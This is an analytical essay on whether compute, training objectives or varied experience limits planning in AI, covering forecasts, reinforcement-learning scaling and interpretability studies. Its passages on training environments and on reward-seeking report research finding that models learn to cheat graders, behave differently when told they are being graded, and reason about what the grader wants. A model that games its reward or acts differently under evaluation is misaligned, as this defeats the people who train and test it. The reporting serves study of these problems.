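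The amount of experience an agent needed had one part that depended only on the task and another that grew in proportion to the horizon, so the total grew by a smaller factor than the horizon did. To use invented numbers, if the fixed part is 100 and the other part equals the horizon, going from 1 step to 256 raises the total from 101 to 356, or about 3.5 times as much experience.

Asked whether this should raise or lower estimates like Cotra's, one of the paper's authors said that depends on prior expectations. Someone who thought the compute needed rises in direct proportion to the horizon should lower their estimate. But the experiment gave a reward at every step, whereas long real tasks often give one only at the end, and accounting for this might raise the estimate again. The results also make it more plausible that reinforcement learning follows regular scaling laws and that the multiplier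 varies a lot between tasks, but neither finding clearly raises or lowers the estimates.

The experiment provides little evidence about planning, because the agent had nothing to plan. It measured only the resources needed for credit assignment. A long plan also requires resources to find a successful sequence of actions in the first place.

### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from 2026, finds that she predicted spending on AI and the price of computation fairly well. Her big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the review puts the figure at 200%. Over five years, the same compute becomes 3.7 times as effective at 30% annual growth and 243 times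 as effective at 200%.

Cotra's main source for the rate of algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered this rate because researchers can improve faster on a well-defined benchmark than on a broad goal nobody has reached. The review argues that progress looks up to ten times slower on an easy task than on the hardest current ones, because researchers have already found most of the savings on the easy task. Cotra had written that she had spent the least time on this part of her model.

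Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Putting the newer figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model moves its forecast for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. Faster growth also makes long horizons less of an obstacle. Going from a one-second to a one-hour horizon adds 6.4 years at the growth rate Cotra expected, but 3.5 years at the rate in the review. For a one-year horizon, the delay falls from 13.5 years to 7.3.

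According to the review, the choice of horizon made little difference to the forecast because the highest and lowest estimates cancelled out in the average. That averaging doesn't apply to someone who is confident that strong planning needs a one-year horizon, and for them seven years is still a long delay.

Early arrival would not show that compute was responsible. Of the 10.7-fold yearly growth, a factor of 3.6 came from more compute and a factor of 3.0 from better methods, so methods contributed 46% on a logarithmic scale. Cotra underestimated research far more than hardware. The figures support the view that compute and a steady flow of ordinary improvements will be enough, but not the view that the methods of 2020 would have done as well by now. They measure efficiency in general, so planning could have improved faster or slower.

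Forecasts based on compute have been both too early and too late. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

### Learning long plans from quick feedback

In Cotra's formula, long plans take a lot of compute to learn only if models have to learn them from long tasks. Two computer scientists argue in an online essay that the difficulty of training on long tasks will keep AI's main advantage in short ones. They point out that as the horizon grows, reinforcement learning needs more special tricks and suitable data become scarcer, so companies may find it most economical to train for fairly short tasks. They also think the distant future is too chaotic for extra intelligence to improve long-range plans much.

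One reply describes an AI that has learned, entirely from quick feedback, how to write code, how servers work and how users behave. It could learn all this without running a software company, and all of it would help it run one. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives this idea some support, since one world model can serve many goals. Another reader asked how such an AI would learn to plan far ahead in practice. A manager can't decide whether to spend the next two years rewriting the program just from knowing that users dislike slow pages.

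Cotra suggests several answers. People can reward an action now because they expect it to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning, combine many of them into a slow search for a good decision, and then learn to imitate the result. DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go, in roughly this way.

The part of a skill that needs long experience may also be very simple. Cotra imagines a robot that must learn to control a complicated body, with feedback at every step, and must also learn to walk left and not right, with feedback only after 10,000 steps. If the first skill takes a million parameters and the second takes ten, the average horizon is

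(1,000,000 × 1 + 10 × 10,000) / 1,000,010 ≈ 1.1 steps.

This is a toy calculation, and Cotra is unsure how well it represents real training. But she notes that OpenAI's Dota program beat people in games of about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of about two minutes. It was excellent at fast combat but mediocre at whole-game strategy, so it won partly because its combat skill reduced the need for long-range planning.

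In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project applies the same idea to human careers. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook one stage at a time and did not need a special skill for making twenty-year plans. He wrote a website, raised money and hired people, and he changed course when something failed. The group infers that an AI with enough general skills, such as learning new skills and choosing which one to use, could handle projects of any length. It expects the step from one-second tasks to one-day tasks to be harder than the step from one year to 100,000 years.

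This is a good reason to doubt that a ten-year plan needs ten-year training tasks. However, knowing when to change course is a large part of planning, and the problem remains if short tasks don't teach a model to do this. The chaos described in the essay is a different kind of limit because it would affect planners trained by any method. One reply was that wealth and technology can keep growing for a long time, so a planner may be able to influence them even if it can't predict the details.

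### Were the general methods discoveries too?

Sceptics can reply that the general methods came from human discoveries, many of them about objectives and architectures, rather than from compute. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares training a model with building a telescope, which is useless without an image to capture and a way to record it. Scaling needs data with almost endless but learnable complexity, and an objective that keeps improving the model as training goes on. A programming agent whose only reward is for passing a fixed set of tests has nothing more to learn from that reward once it passes them all.

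Even Sutton's best example, Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess, contained human knowledge. According to a description Cotra quotes, its formula for judging positions included terms for features such as the safety of the king. The machine set the weights of these terms by analysing thousands of master games, but people had chosen the terms.

Supporters of the compute view can accept all this and answer that few discoveries were needed, and that none of the main ones was specific to planning. Next-word prediction and the Transformer were ways of modelling language. Hilton and colleagues used two closely related learning algorithms for everything from labelling digits to playing Dota. Branwen suggests that even the older recurrent networks would probably have worked, because the Transformer's main advantage is efficiency.

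But an efficiency advantage can be decisive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over an older recurrent network grows with scale. If a planning method had a similarly growing advantage, a laboratory without it would fall further behind with every increase in compute.

The forecaster Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a more drastic change, a new paradigm that no estimate of efficiency could capture. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that no such change had happened by 2026. The closest it finds is a jump around 2024 in the length of tasks that models could complete, when they began to use much more compute while answering. AI Futures Project quotes a different possible explanation from METR, a group that measures these task lengths: developers had started to use reinforcement learning to train models on the outcomes of their actions. Reinforcement learning was already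 a decades-old general method, so Sutton could count this as a success for his view. But using it also changed the training objective, which the sceptics had said progress would require.

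## The view that varied experience and feedback are the limit

Reinforcement learning can teach a model only from tasks that someone can set and grade. A third group of forecasters thinks current methods and compute are adequate, and that the limit is now a shortage of tasks that are long, realistic and checkable at once. A competition maths problem is easy to check but short. Running a company for a year is long and realistic, but nobody can repeat it thousands of times and score the results.

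The best analogy for this view comes from the history of language models. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes web crawling as a "novelty pump". Researchers kept training models to predict the next word while making them larger, and almost every new page contained something unfamiliar, so memorising was not enough. No comparable collection of long plans and their results exists. One reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that enough varied training tasks might do for agency what pretraining did for common sense. The resulting agent would be able to enter an unfamiliar situation and work things out as it goes, keeping notes for itself.

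### How people build and grade training environments

A training environment consists of a starting situation, a set of actions and a grader. For a software task, engineers might copy a program as it was just before someone fixed a bug, give the model a description of the bug and a command line, and keep some tests hidden. The model reads and edits files, then ends the attempt itself. The grader runs the hidden tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. The model attempts each task many times, and training relies on differences between the scores. The task therefore has to be easy enough that some attempts succeed and hard enough that others fail.

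Most of this is manual work. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, researchers design the environments, write the graders, define the tasks and arrange them into a curriculum, and may have to start again for each new capability. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

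Graders can also reward the wrong thing. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay from September 2026, says that many automatically graded tasks seemed malformed or impossible, and so mainly trained models to cheat. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. It learned to cheat on other graded tasks too, but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version unless the researchers told it that it was being graded. So a habit can transfer widely among training environments without reaching ordinary use, and the same may be true of planning.

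Better training can apparently reduce the cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time. Several other developers' models had rates above 10%.

For some long tasks, even a careful designer can't write a good grader. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Patel points out that Copernicus's 1543 theory that the planets circle the sun made less accurate predictions than the old earth-centred theory. A grader that scored predictions would have penalised the better theory. Copernicus's theory also implied that the stars should appear to shift slightly as the earth moves, but nobody measured this shift until 1838.

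One way to get more experience is to let models generate it. Induction Labs, the company in the IBTimes UK article, let a model explore a computer terminal freely, and it reached up to five times more diverse states than a model following a fixed policy. The company then trained a world model on this experience alone, and that model simulated a terminal better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did. But a terminal responds to every command immediately, and free exploration is much less helpful when the result of an action takes a year to appear.

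### Feedback per unit of compute

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. Suppose a laboratory can run a million steps of training, every step takes the same amount of compute, and each attempt gets one grade at the end.

| | 10-step task | 10,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 100 |
| Maximum feedback per step | 0.1 bits | 0.0001 bits |
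| Maximum total feedback | 100,000 bits | 100 bits |

These maximums assume that half of the attempts succeed. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, a grade carries about 0.011 bits on average, and the 100 long attempts yield about 1.1 bits in total. There is also a 90% chance that all 100 fail, leaving no success to reinforce. At the same success rate, the short task would produce about 100 successes.

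Grading the long task every 100 steps would raise its maximum to 10,000 bits. This approach, called horizon reduction, works only if the grader can tell at step 100 whether the attempt is going well. In Go, a program can evaluate its own progress. Patel's introduction to his interview *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* explains that AlphaGo's search suggests a better action at every move, which gives the network a target to learn from. Simple reinforcement learning on a language model requires identifying which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

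### Ord's estimates

In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the effect of this inefficiency. He used OpenAI's published charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

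The second slope is about half the first, so rising from 20% to 80% would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times as much training compute. (Calculating from the rounded percentages gives a little over 4,000.) A chart for the next model, o3, fits this fairly well, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much training.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers had estimated that matching one such step by thinking longer takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking longer does, so matching the step would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

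Early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because companies had spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, spending ten times as much on it raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought in October 2025 that leading companies were close to this point. He also found that most of the benefit came from letting models use longer chains of thought, which add to the cost of every use.

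Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that these estimates rest on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one small-scale comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns since o3. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, so long chains of thought don't stay expensive.

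Another objection, from the online discussion *How well does RL scale*, is that poor information efficiency can't by itself explain a shallow slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same information, its curve would shift along the logarithmic axis without getting flatter. The curve would flatten only if efficiency fell during training.

This can happen when answers get longer. Answers from DeepSeek's R1 model grew roughly in proportion to the number of training rounds, from 500 tokens to about 9,000. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of rounds, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many rounds, which halves the slope. Ord agreed that longer answers could be part of the explanation.

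The same commenter suspected that models were also overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of too few training tasks. At first it was cheaper for companies to add compute than tasks, but as the compute bill grows, spending on better tasks becomes the better value. The commenter therefore guessed that matching 100 times as much pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, far less than Ord's figure of a million. If that is right, a shortage of good tasks explains part of what Ord measured.

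*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a formula for how far compute can go. The share of tasks that a model passes after training with compute C approximately follows

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 80% for A and 1 for B, the model passes 50% of tasks at C_mid, 75% with ten times as much compute and 79% with a hundred times as much. After that, only a higher ceiling would help much. But a ceiling can come from the training method as well as from the tasks, so a flat curve doesn't show which of them to improve.

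### Is the shortage only a symptom?

Patel draws a different conclusion from the effort that goes into training environments. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in building in skills one at a time. If they won't, human-level AI is not close, because people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might need.

Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that a separate training process for each would not be worthwhile. He similarly thinks that robotics mainly lacks a good learning algorithm, because people can learn to operate existing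 robots by remote control with very little practice.

Patel also quotes Beren Millidge, who argues that recent progress owes a lot to the billions of dollars companies have paid doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge compares this with expert systems, older programs that contained rules written by specialists, except that specialists now supply examples of their reasoning. He thinks the need for so much expert work suggests that models lack the core of general learning, so he now expects human-level AI slightly later.

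If Patel and Millidge are right, the shortage of experience is real but comes from a poor learning method. Companies' spending on training tasks is fairly weak evidence for this. A company might buy Excel tasks because its customers want help with Excel now, even if it expects future models not to need such training. Patel accepts that it makes sense to build skill with common tools into a model once, though he thinks most jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular company.

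The reader who hoped for general agents adds that thousands of copies of a model could gather experience, notice which skills they lack, and build environments to train them. The copies might learn a new job sooner than a person would, even if they needed 1,000 times as much experience. The reader admits that this would not work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars. Many of the longest plans are for similarly rare events.

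### What varied training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make some traits more common in a model during reinforcement learning. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward, which means thinking about what the grader wants and acting accordingly. *Physics of RL* also argues that much of the same reasoning applies to other habits of thought that help in enough of the training environments.

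An example shows why variety could favour such habits. Suppose a laboratory can run 10,000 attempts. If all of them are in one environment, the model can practise a trick that works only there up to 10,000 times. If the laboratory spreads them evenly over 1,000 environments, the model can practise each local trick at most ten times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000 attempts, as long as what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

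This is encouraging for planning, because working out the consequences of an action before taking it helps in many environments, so varied training might favour it over a separate habit for each task. But Van der Weij and colleagues focus mainly on undesirable traits, and the toy model deals with reward-seeking, so neither work is a study of planning.

Reward-seeking can also work across environments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that tracking the grader earns high rewards under almost any reward function. It also cites earlier evidence that an o3 model without safety training reasoned more about the grader as reinforcement learning continued.

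In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking win out over local skills if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as they do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs. The simulations also assume that getting better at a task through reward-seeking doesn't improve local skills, or vice versa, which the author calls unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that foresighted planning and reward-seeking are separate traits, so an AI can have either without the other. Variety alone therefore doesn't guarantee a planner. If all the environments are short, a strategy can work in all of them without looking far ahead.

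### What would separate the three views

People who think compute is the limit can agree with much of this view. Both sides expect existing methods to work, and long attempts use up compute, so a laboratory with more of it can collect more feedback from the same tasks. They disagree about whether a laboratory with plenty of compute could still make progress after running out of useful tasks.

This view overlaps with scepticism about training methods, because improving the feedback can mean changing the training objective. A reward for reaching the halfway point, for example, does both. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, adds another connection. Researchers still mostly use variants of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from around 2016. Vinitsky thinks that better algorithms exist but researchers can't identify them, because they have no agreed way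 to tell from benchmark results which algorithm will do best on the problems they care about. A wider range of realistic tasks could therefore help researchers choose better methods, as well as giving models more to learn from.

To test these views, researchers could train copies of one model with the same algorithm and compute, varying only the number and variety of long environments, and then test every copy on unfamiliar kinds of long tasks. Adding a few long examples to otherwise short training is a smaller version of this experiment. If scores rose with variety, experience would be the limit. If variety made little difference but more training on the same tasks raised scores, compute would be the limit. If the models mastered their training tasks but failed the unfamiliar ones regardless of variety or compute, and a new objective or representation then helped, the limit would be the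 objective or representation, as the sceptics argue.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If 100 long attempts are spread over 100 environments, each environment gets only one, and a model may fail to learn from any of them. Variety could then appear useless even if it would help at a larger scale.

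## Do larger models learn to plan under unchanged training?

If compute is the main limit, larger models should plan better even when nothing else about their training changes. Much of the evidence comes from the star graph, a puzzle designed to be as simple as possible while still requiring a model to look ahead (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024, *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*).

### A puzzle with one decision

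In a star graph, several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. This example has two branches:

```
14 → 8  → 31 → 5
14 → 27 → 2  → 19
```

The model gets the connections in random order (2→19, 14→8, 31→5, 14→27, 8→31, 27→2) instead of this drawing, along with an instruction to get from 14 to 19. Only the first step requires a decision. The branches are equally long and the numbers are random, so nothing near 14 shows whether to go to 8 or 27. A model that guesses will be right half the time with two branches and a fifth of the time with five. The easiest solution is to work backwards from 19. Point 19 comes after 2, which comes after 27, which comes after 14, so the first step is 27.

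Next-token training makes this hard to learn because the model can see the correct path up to each number it is learning to predict. Once it has seen "14, 27", it can find the next number by looking for the connection that starts with 27, and it can find 19 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

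After the model has learned this shortcut, only the first number still gives it feedback about planning, and a procedure that makes only one mistake in tracing the branch does no better than a guess. If the network could learn any of ten operations for each of five steps, training would have to find the right one of 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations without any signal that it was getting closer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks, including a version of GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text, on 200,000 star graphs. The networks fitted their training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than chance. When the researchers forced a network to start down a random branch, it nearly always followed that branch to the end, even if it was the wrong one. But networks that learned to write the path backward from the goal could solve the puzzle.

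Making the network larger doesn't remove the shortcut. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on graphs with two paths of five points. Networks trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy at every network size and amount of data tested. Networks trained to predict the next two tokens at once found every path after training on 500,000 examples.

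Huang and colleagues then tried graphs that fork at every point, so that looking up the next connection no longer gives the answer. On these graphs, next-token training did improve with larger networks and more data. Predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, especially when the network was small or data were scarce. This is good evidence for the compute view, because scale partly made up for a worse objective once the shortcut was gone.

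### Mixing easy and hard puzzles

The failure on star graphs also depends on the training examples. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a tiny six-layer network to name the next point on a path through graphs of many shapes. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and goals become exponentially rarer with distance. A network trained on such graphs did badly when the goal was further away. The researchers therefore created a training set that ruled out shortcuts and contained equal numbers of puzzles at every distance up to 20 steps. After 883 million examples, a network trained on this set was nearly perfect at all of these distances.

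The network had learned a search procedure. For every point in the graph, it stored a record of the other points reachable from there, and each layer combined these records. If one layer has recorded that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, the next can record that 1 leads to 5. The number of points in a record can double at each layer, so six layers could in theory cover 2⁶ = 64 points. But the network did not always combine the largest records available. A network trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

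However, Saparov and colleagues found no clear relation between a network's size and how much training it needed to learn the procedure on graphs of up to 31 points. When they enlarged the graphs but not the network, the share of successful training runs fell almost to zero. Writing out the search step by step made the task easier, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. In that version, larger networks learned from fewer examples but used more computation overall. All these networks were small, and the researchers accept that much larger ones might behave differently.

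*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that even the original star graph becomes learnable after minor changes, most of which leave next-token prediction in place. These include training on branches of different lengths and putting the goal at a random point along the branch instead of always at the end. Both give the network shorter versions of the same problem, and a network that can trace a branch back by one step only has to repeat this to trace it back by two. The Clever Hans shortcut was still available in some of these experiments, so it can't fully explain the original failure.

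All of Frydenlund's solutions stopped working as the graphs got larger. He also found that some networks could output the correct first point of a branch but not the point at its far end, although following a branch involves no choices. He concludes that the star graph is hard mainly because the network has to piece together a shuffled branch, and he warns against treating it as a test of planning in general.

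Networks do much better if they learn the graph in advance. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise the connections of a single huge star graph and to write the full paths to some of its endpoints. The networks could then find paths to other endpoints, even on massive graphs, although they had failed on the small graphs in the original puzzle. Their internal representations placed points close together if they were close on the graph, which made finding a path more like moving towards a known location than searching through many steps.

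Good scores on familiar puzzles can also be misleading. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes two-layer networks that learned to tell which points in a random graph are connected. They were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they almost never got the whole answer right on graphs made of two separate chains, and adding layers didn't help.

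### How many steps models can discover

Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed completely, while Saparov and colleagues' tiny network could look 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing between discovering a strategy and executing it. A network trained on puzzles of mixed lengths can learn the strategy on short ones and then extend it to longer ones. To find out what models discover without this help, Xu and colleagues trained each model on puzzles of a single length and gave it feedback only on the first step of the path.

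They scored the models by how much better they did than chance. With k branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

so guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. The table shows the longest puzzle on which each model was clearly better than chance for at least one number of branches. None of the models could write out any reasoning.

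| Model | How it learned the puzzle | Longest puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | Fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | Fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

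(Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned from text. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4. Without examples in the prompt, it reached five steps.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that scale does little for the depth of latent planning. Giving the small network more layers, up to 32, did not let it plan more than three steps. Scale helped more with breadth. The 7-billion-parameter model perfectly solved three-step puzzles with ten branches, which the small network could not solve.

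The table does show some gain from size. In both Qwen families, a model roughly four times as large managed one more step, despite training on fewer examples. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 at about the same size also added a step. But if each further step took another fourfold increase in size, getting from 5 steps to 20 would require a model about a billion (4¹⁵) times as large.

These results are also best cases. The larger Qwen 3 model solved five-step puzzles with four or five branches, but not with two, three or ten. GPT-4o failed with four branches and succeeded with all the other numbers. This irregular pattern suggests that luck affects whether a model learns the strategy in a given training run, so a difference of one step between two models may not mean much.

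None of the fine-tuned models learned anything useful from training on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps, yet models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some puzzles of up to eight steps. The networks could therefore carry out the longer computation, but training on the longer puzzles did not teach them to do so.

Models learned the strategy much more easily when the training answers showed it to them. The language models that wrote out the path backwards needed only about 20 training updates to master 20-step puzzles. Xu and colleagues then trained the small network on written paths and gradually removed the written steps. With this training, the same network learned to plan six steps ahead internally instead of three, though only with two branches.

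These experiments are a severe test. They use one toy task with no helpful hints, whereas real problems usually contain some. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, and more might have helped, though extra data did not raise the limit for the open models. The strongest current models normally write out their reasoning, so a limit on latent planning does not cap what they can plan overall. Training on a single distance is also artificial. Ordinary text contains both short and long plans, which should help models build up from short plans to long ones, but like the random graphs, it probably has far more short ones.

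### Planning a word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested latent planning on a more natural task, choosing "a" or "an" before a noun such as "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models, trained in the usual way, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4-billion and 8-billion models did better, and the 14-billion model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

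Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the smaller models' failures. Another test began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model had to work out that one dog remained before choosing between "is" and "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but did not use the result early enough to choose the right verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

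Hanna and Ameisen also made the features for the planned word five times as strong in cases where a model had failed. This made "an" much more likely, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. So those models already had part of the mechanism, but few of the relevant features were active when the models failed.

The researchers tested whether the feature for "accountant" is simply associated with the word "an", in which case this might not be planning. They changed the planning features while holding all the others fixed, and the effect became much weaker. Much of the influence must therefore pass through other features, including ones that select the article, as it would if the model were choosing "an" to suit the noun.

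The models planned much less when they wrote rhymes. Given the first line of a couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model completed the rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyming sound with features for a different sound, the larger models ended the line with the new sound about 40% of the time, which shows that the features influenced the last word.

Planning also requires the rest of the line to prepare for that word. A poet who wants to end on "rabbit" has to bring in an animal first. The models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original line as from a line they wrote while aiming for the new sound, which suggests that they usually weren't preparing for it. Larger models did sometimes prepare for a short phrase, such as "in the night", but seldom for a whole line.

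Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal. Models first learn to plan in common cases where planning most improves their predictions. They also use different mechanisms to choose an article and to finish a couplet. The order of learning fits Branwen's expectation that next-word prediction teaches the least rewarded skills last. The findings also support the sceptics' premise that planning is many different computations, at least in models of this size.

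They suggest that part of the reason is the same feature of training that causes trouble on the star graph. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model continues as if it had planned correctly. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words, so a badly planned beginning can spoil the result.

### Planning and improvising in the same model

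A smaller model can plan further ahead in some tasks, but it does so inconsistently. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They classed the model as planning if an internal feature represented a later token, and suppressing that feature changed the next token and the tokens in between and removed the later token from the output. They classed the model as improvising if the feature mattered only just before the token appeared.

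One task was to sort a list of school subjects by their marks, which were the second item in each entry. Python counts from zero, so the program needs a 1 to refer to the second item. Eight tokens before writing that 1, when the model was about to write a comma, a feature for "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and it never wrote the instruction to sort by marks.

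Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the results for the other 36 were inconclusive. They found no rule that predicted when it would plan, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising within a single program.

Gemma also improvised the second line of a rhyming couplet, whereas a larger model had planned its own. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and that suppressing "rabbit" made it write a different line ending in "habit". Gemma's line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", also rhymed, but the features for "habit" had no effect until the last word. A correct answer therefore does not by itself show that a model planned.

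The comparison with Qwen-3 suggests that planning depends on more than model size. Gemma planned several tokens ahead in code, while Qwen-3 models of about the same size could not plan for a single noun. Code is well represented in Gemma's training data, so this fits the idea that models learn to plan first in familiar kinds of task. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies used different models and tests.

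Nainani and colleagues also compared this model with an earlier version that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The earlier version solved all 11 tasks on which the later version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the later version planned. In one failure, the earlier version prepared for two different formulas at once and wrote the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the wrong plan, it wrote the correct formula. They infer that instruction training improved existing plans but did not create the ability to plan. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement because they chose only tasks that the later version could solve.

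### Learning to plan in Sokoban

Reinforcement learning can produce internal planning even when nobody builds a planner into the system. One example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push, even early on, can make the puzzle impossible.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays this game. "Model-free" means the training method does not give the agent a world model or a search procedure. According to Nainani and colleagues, the agent's internal state still encodes the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. They also describe similar work on a chess network, which represents the best moves up to three turns ahead.

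The Sokoban result is a counterexample to the strongest version of the sceptics' argument, because a generic training method produced planning in a task that requires it. An agent that ignores later moves in Sokoban leaves boxes stuck, and it has to continue from the position its mistakes created, whereas a language model during training sees the correct text after every wrong prediction.

But the result concerns a single game in which the rules never change, the goal is clear and an agent can make a huge number of attempts. It doesn't show that an agent could learn to plan the same way on tasks without a fast simulator, or that skill in Sokoban would transfer to other tasks. People who think planning is limited by a lack of experience would expect the method to work here, since a simulated warehouse supplies as much feedback as the trainer wants.

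### What this means for the three views

The best evidence for the compute view is that larger Qwen-3 models planned for words that smaller ones did not. The star graph results support it less, since a vast increase in model size added only a few more steps. Supporters of the compute view can reply that models don't need deep latent planning if they can write their plans down. This is a strong reply, but it depends on models learning a good written strategy, and Xu and colleagues gave their models the strategy.

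The evidence suggests that next-token prediction teaches planning only when the data don't offer an easier way to predict the next token. Predicting two tokens instead of one solved a puzzle that larger networks and more data did not, which supports criticism of the training method. But in Frydenlund's experiments, changing the training examples was often enough, which counts against blaming next-token prediction itself.

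These experiments support the experience view most, because a tiny network trained on a good mixture of puzzles looked further ahead than far larger models trained without one. However, Saparov and colleagues could generate as many examples as they liked, and their networks still had trouble with larger graphs, which making the networks larger didn't solve.

A better test would train models of many sizes, from a few million parameters to tens of billions, on text that includes many kinds of planning puzzle. One set would train mostly on short puzzles, as in random graphs, and another on equal numbers of puzzles of each length. A third would train on the same puzzles as the first but learn to predict several tokens at once. Researchers would repeat each run several times, because results vary by chance, and test every model on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, with and without written steps.

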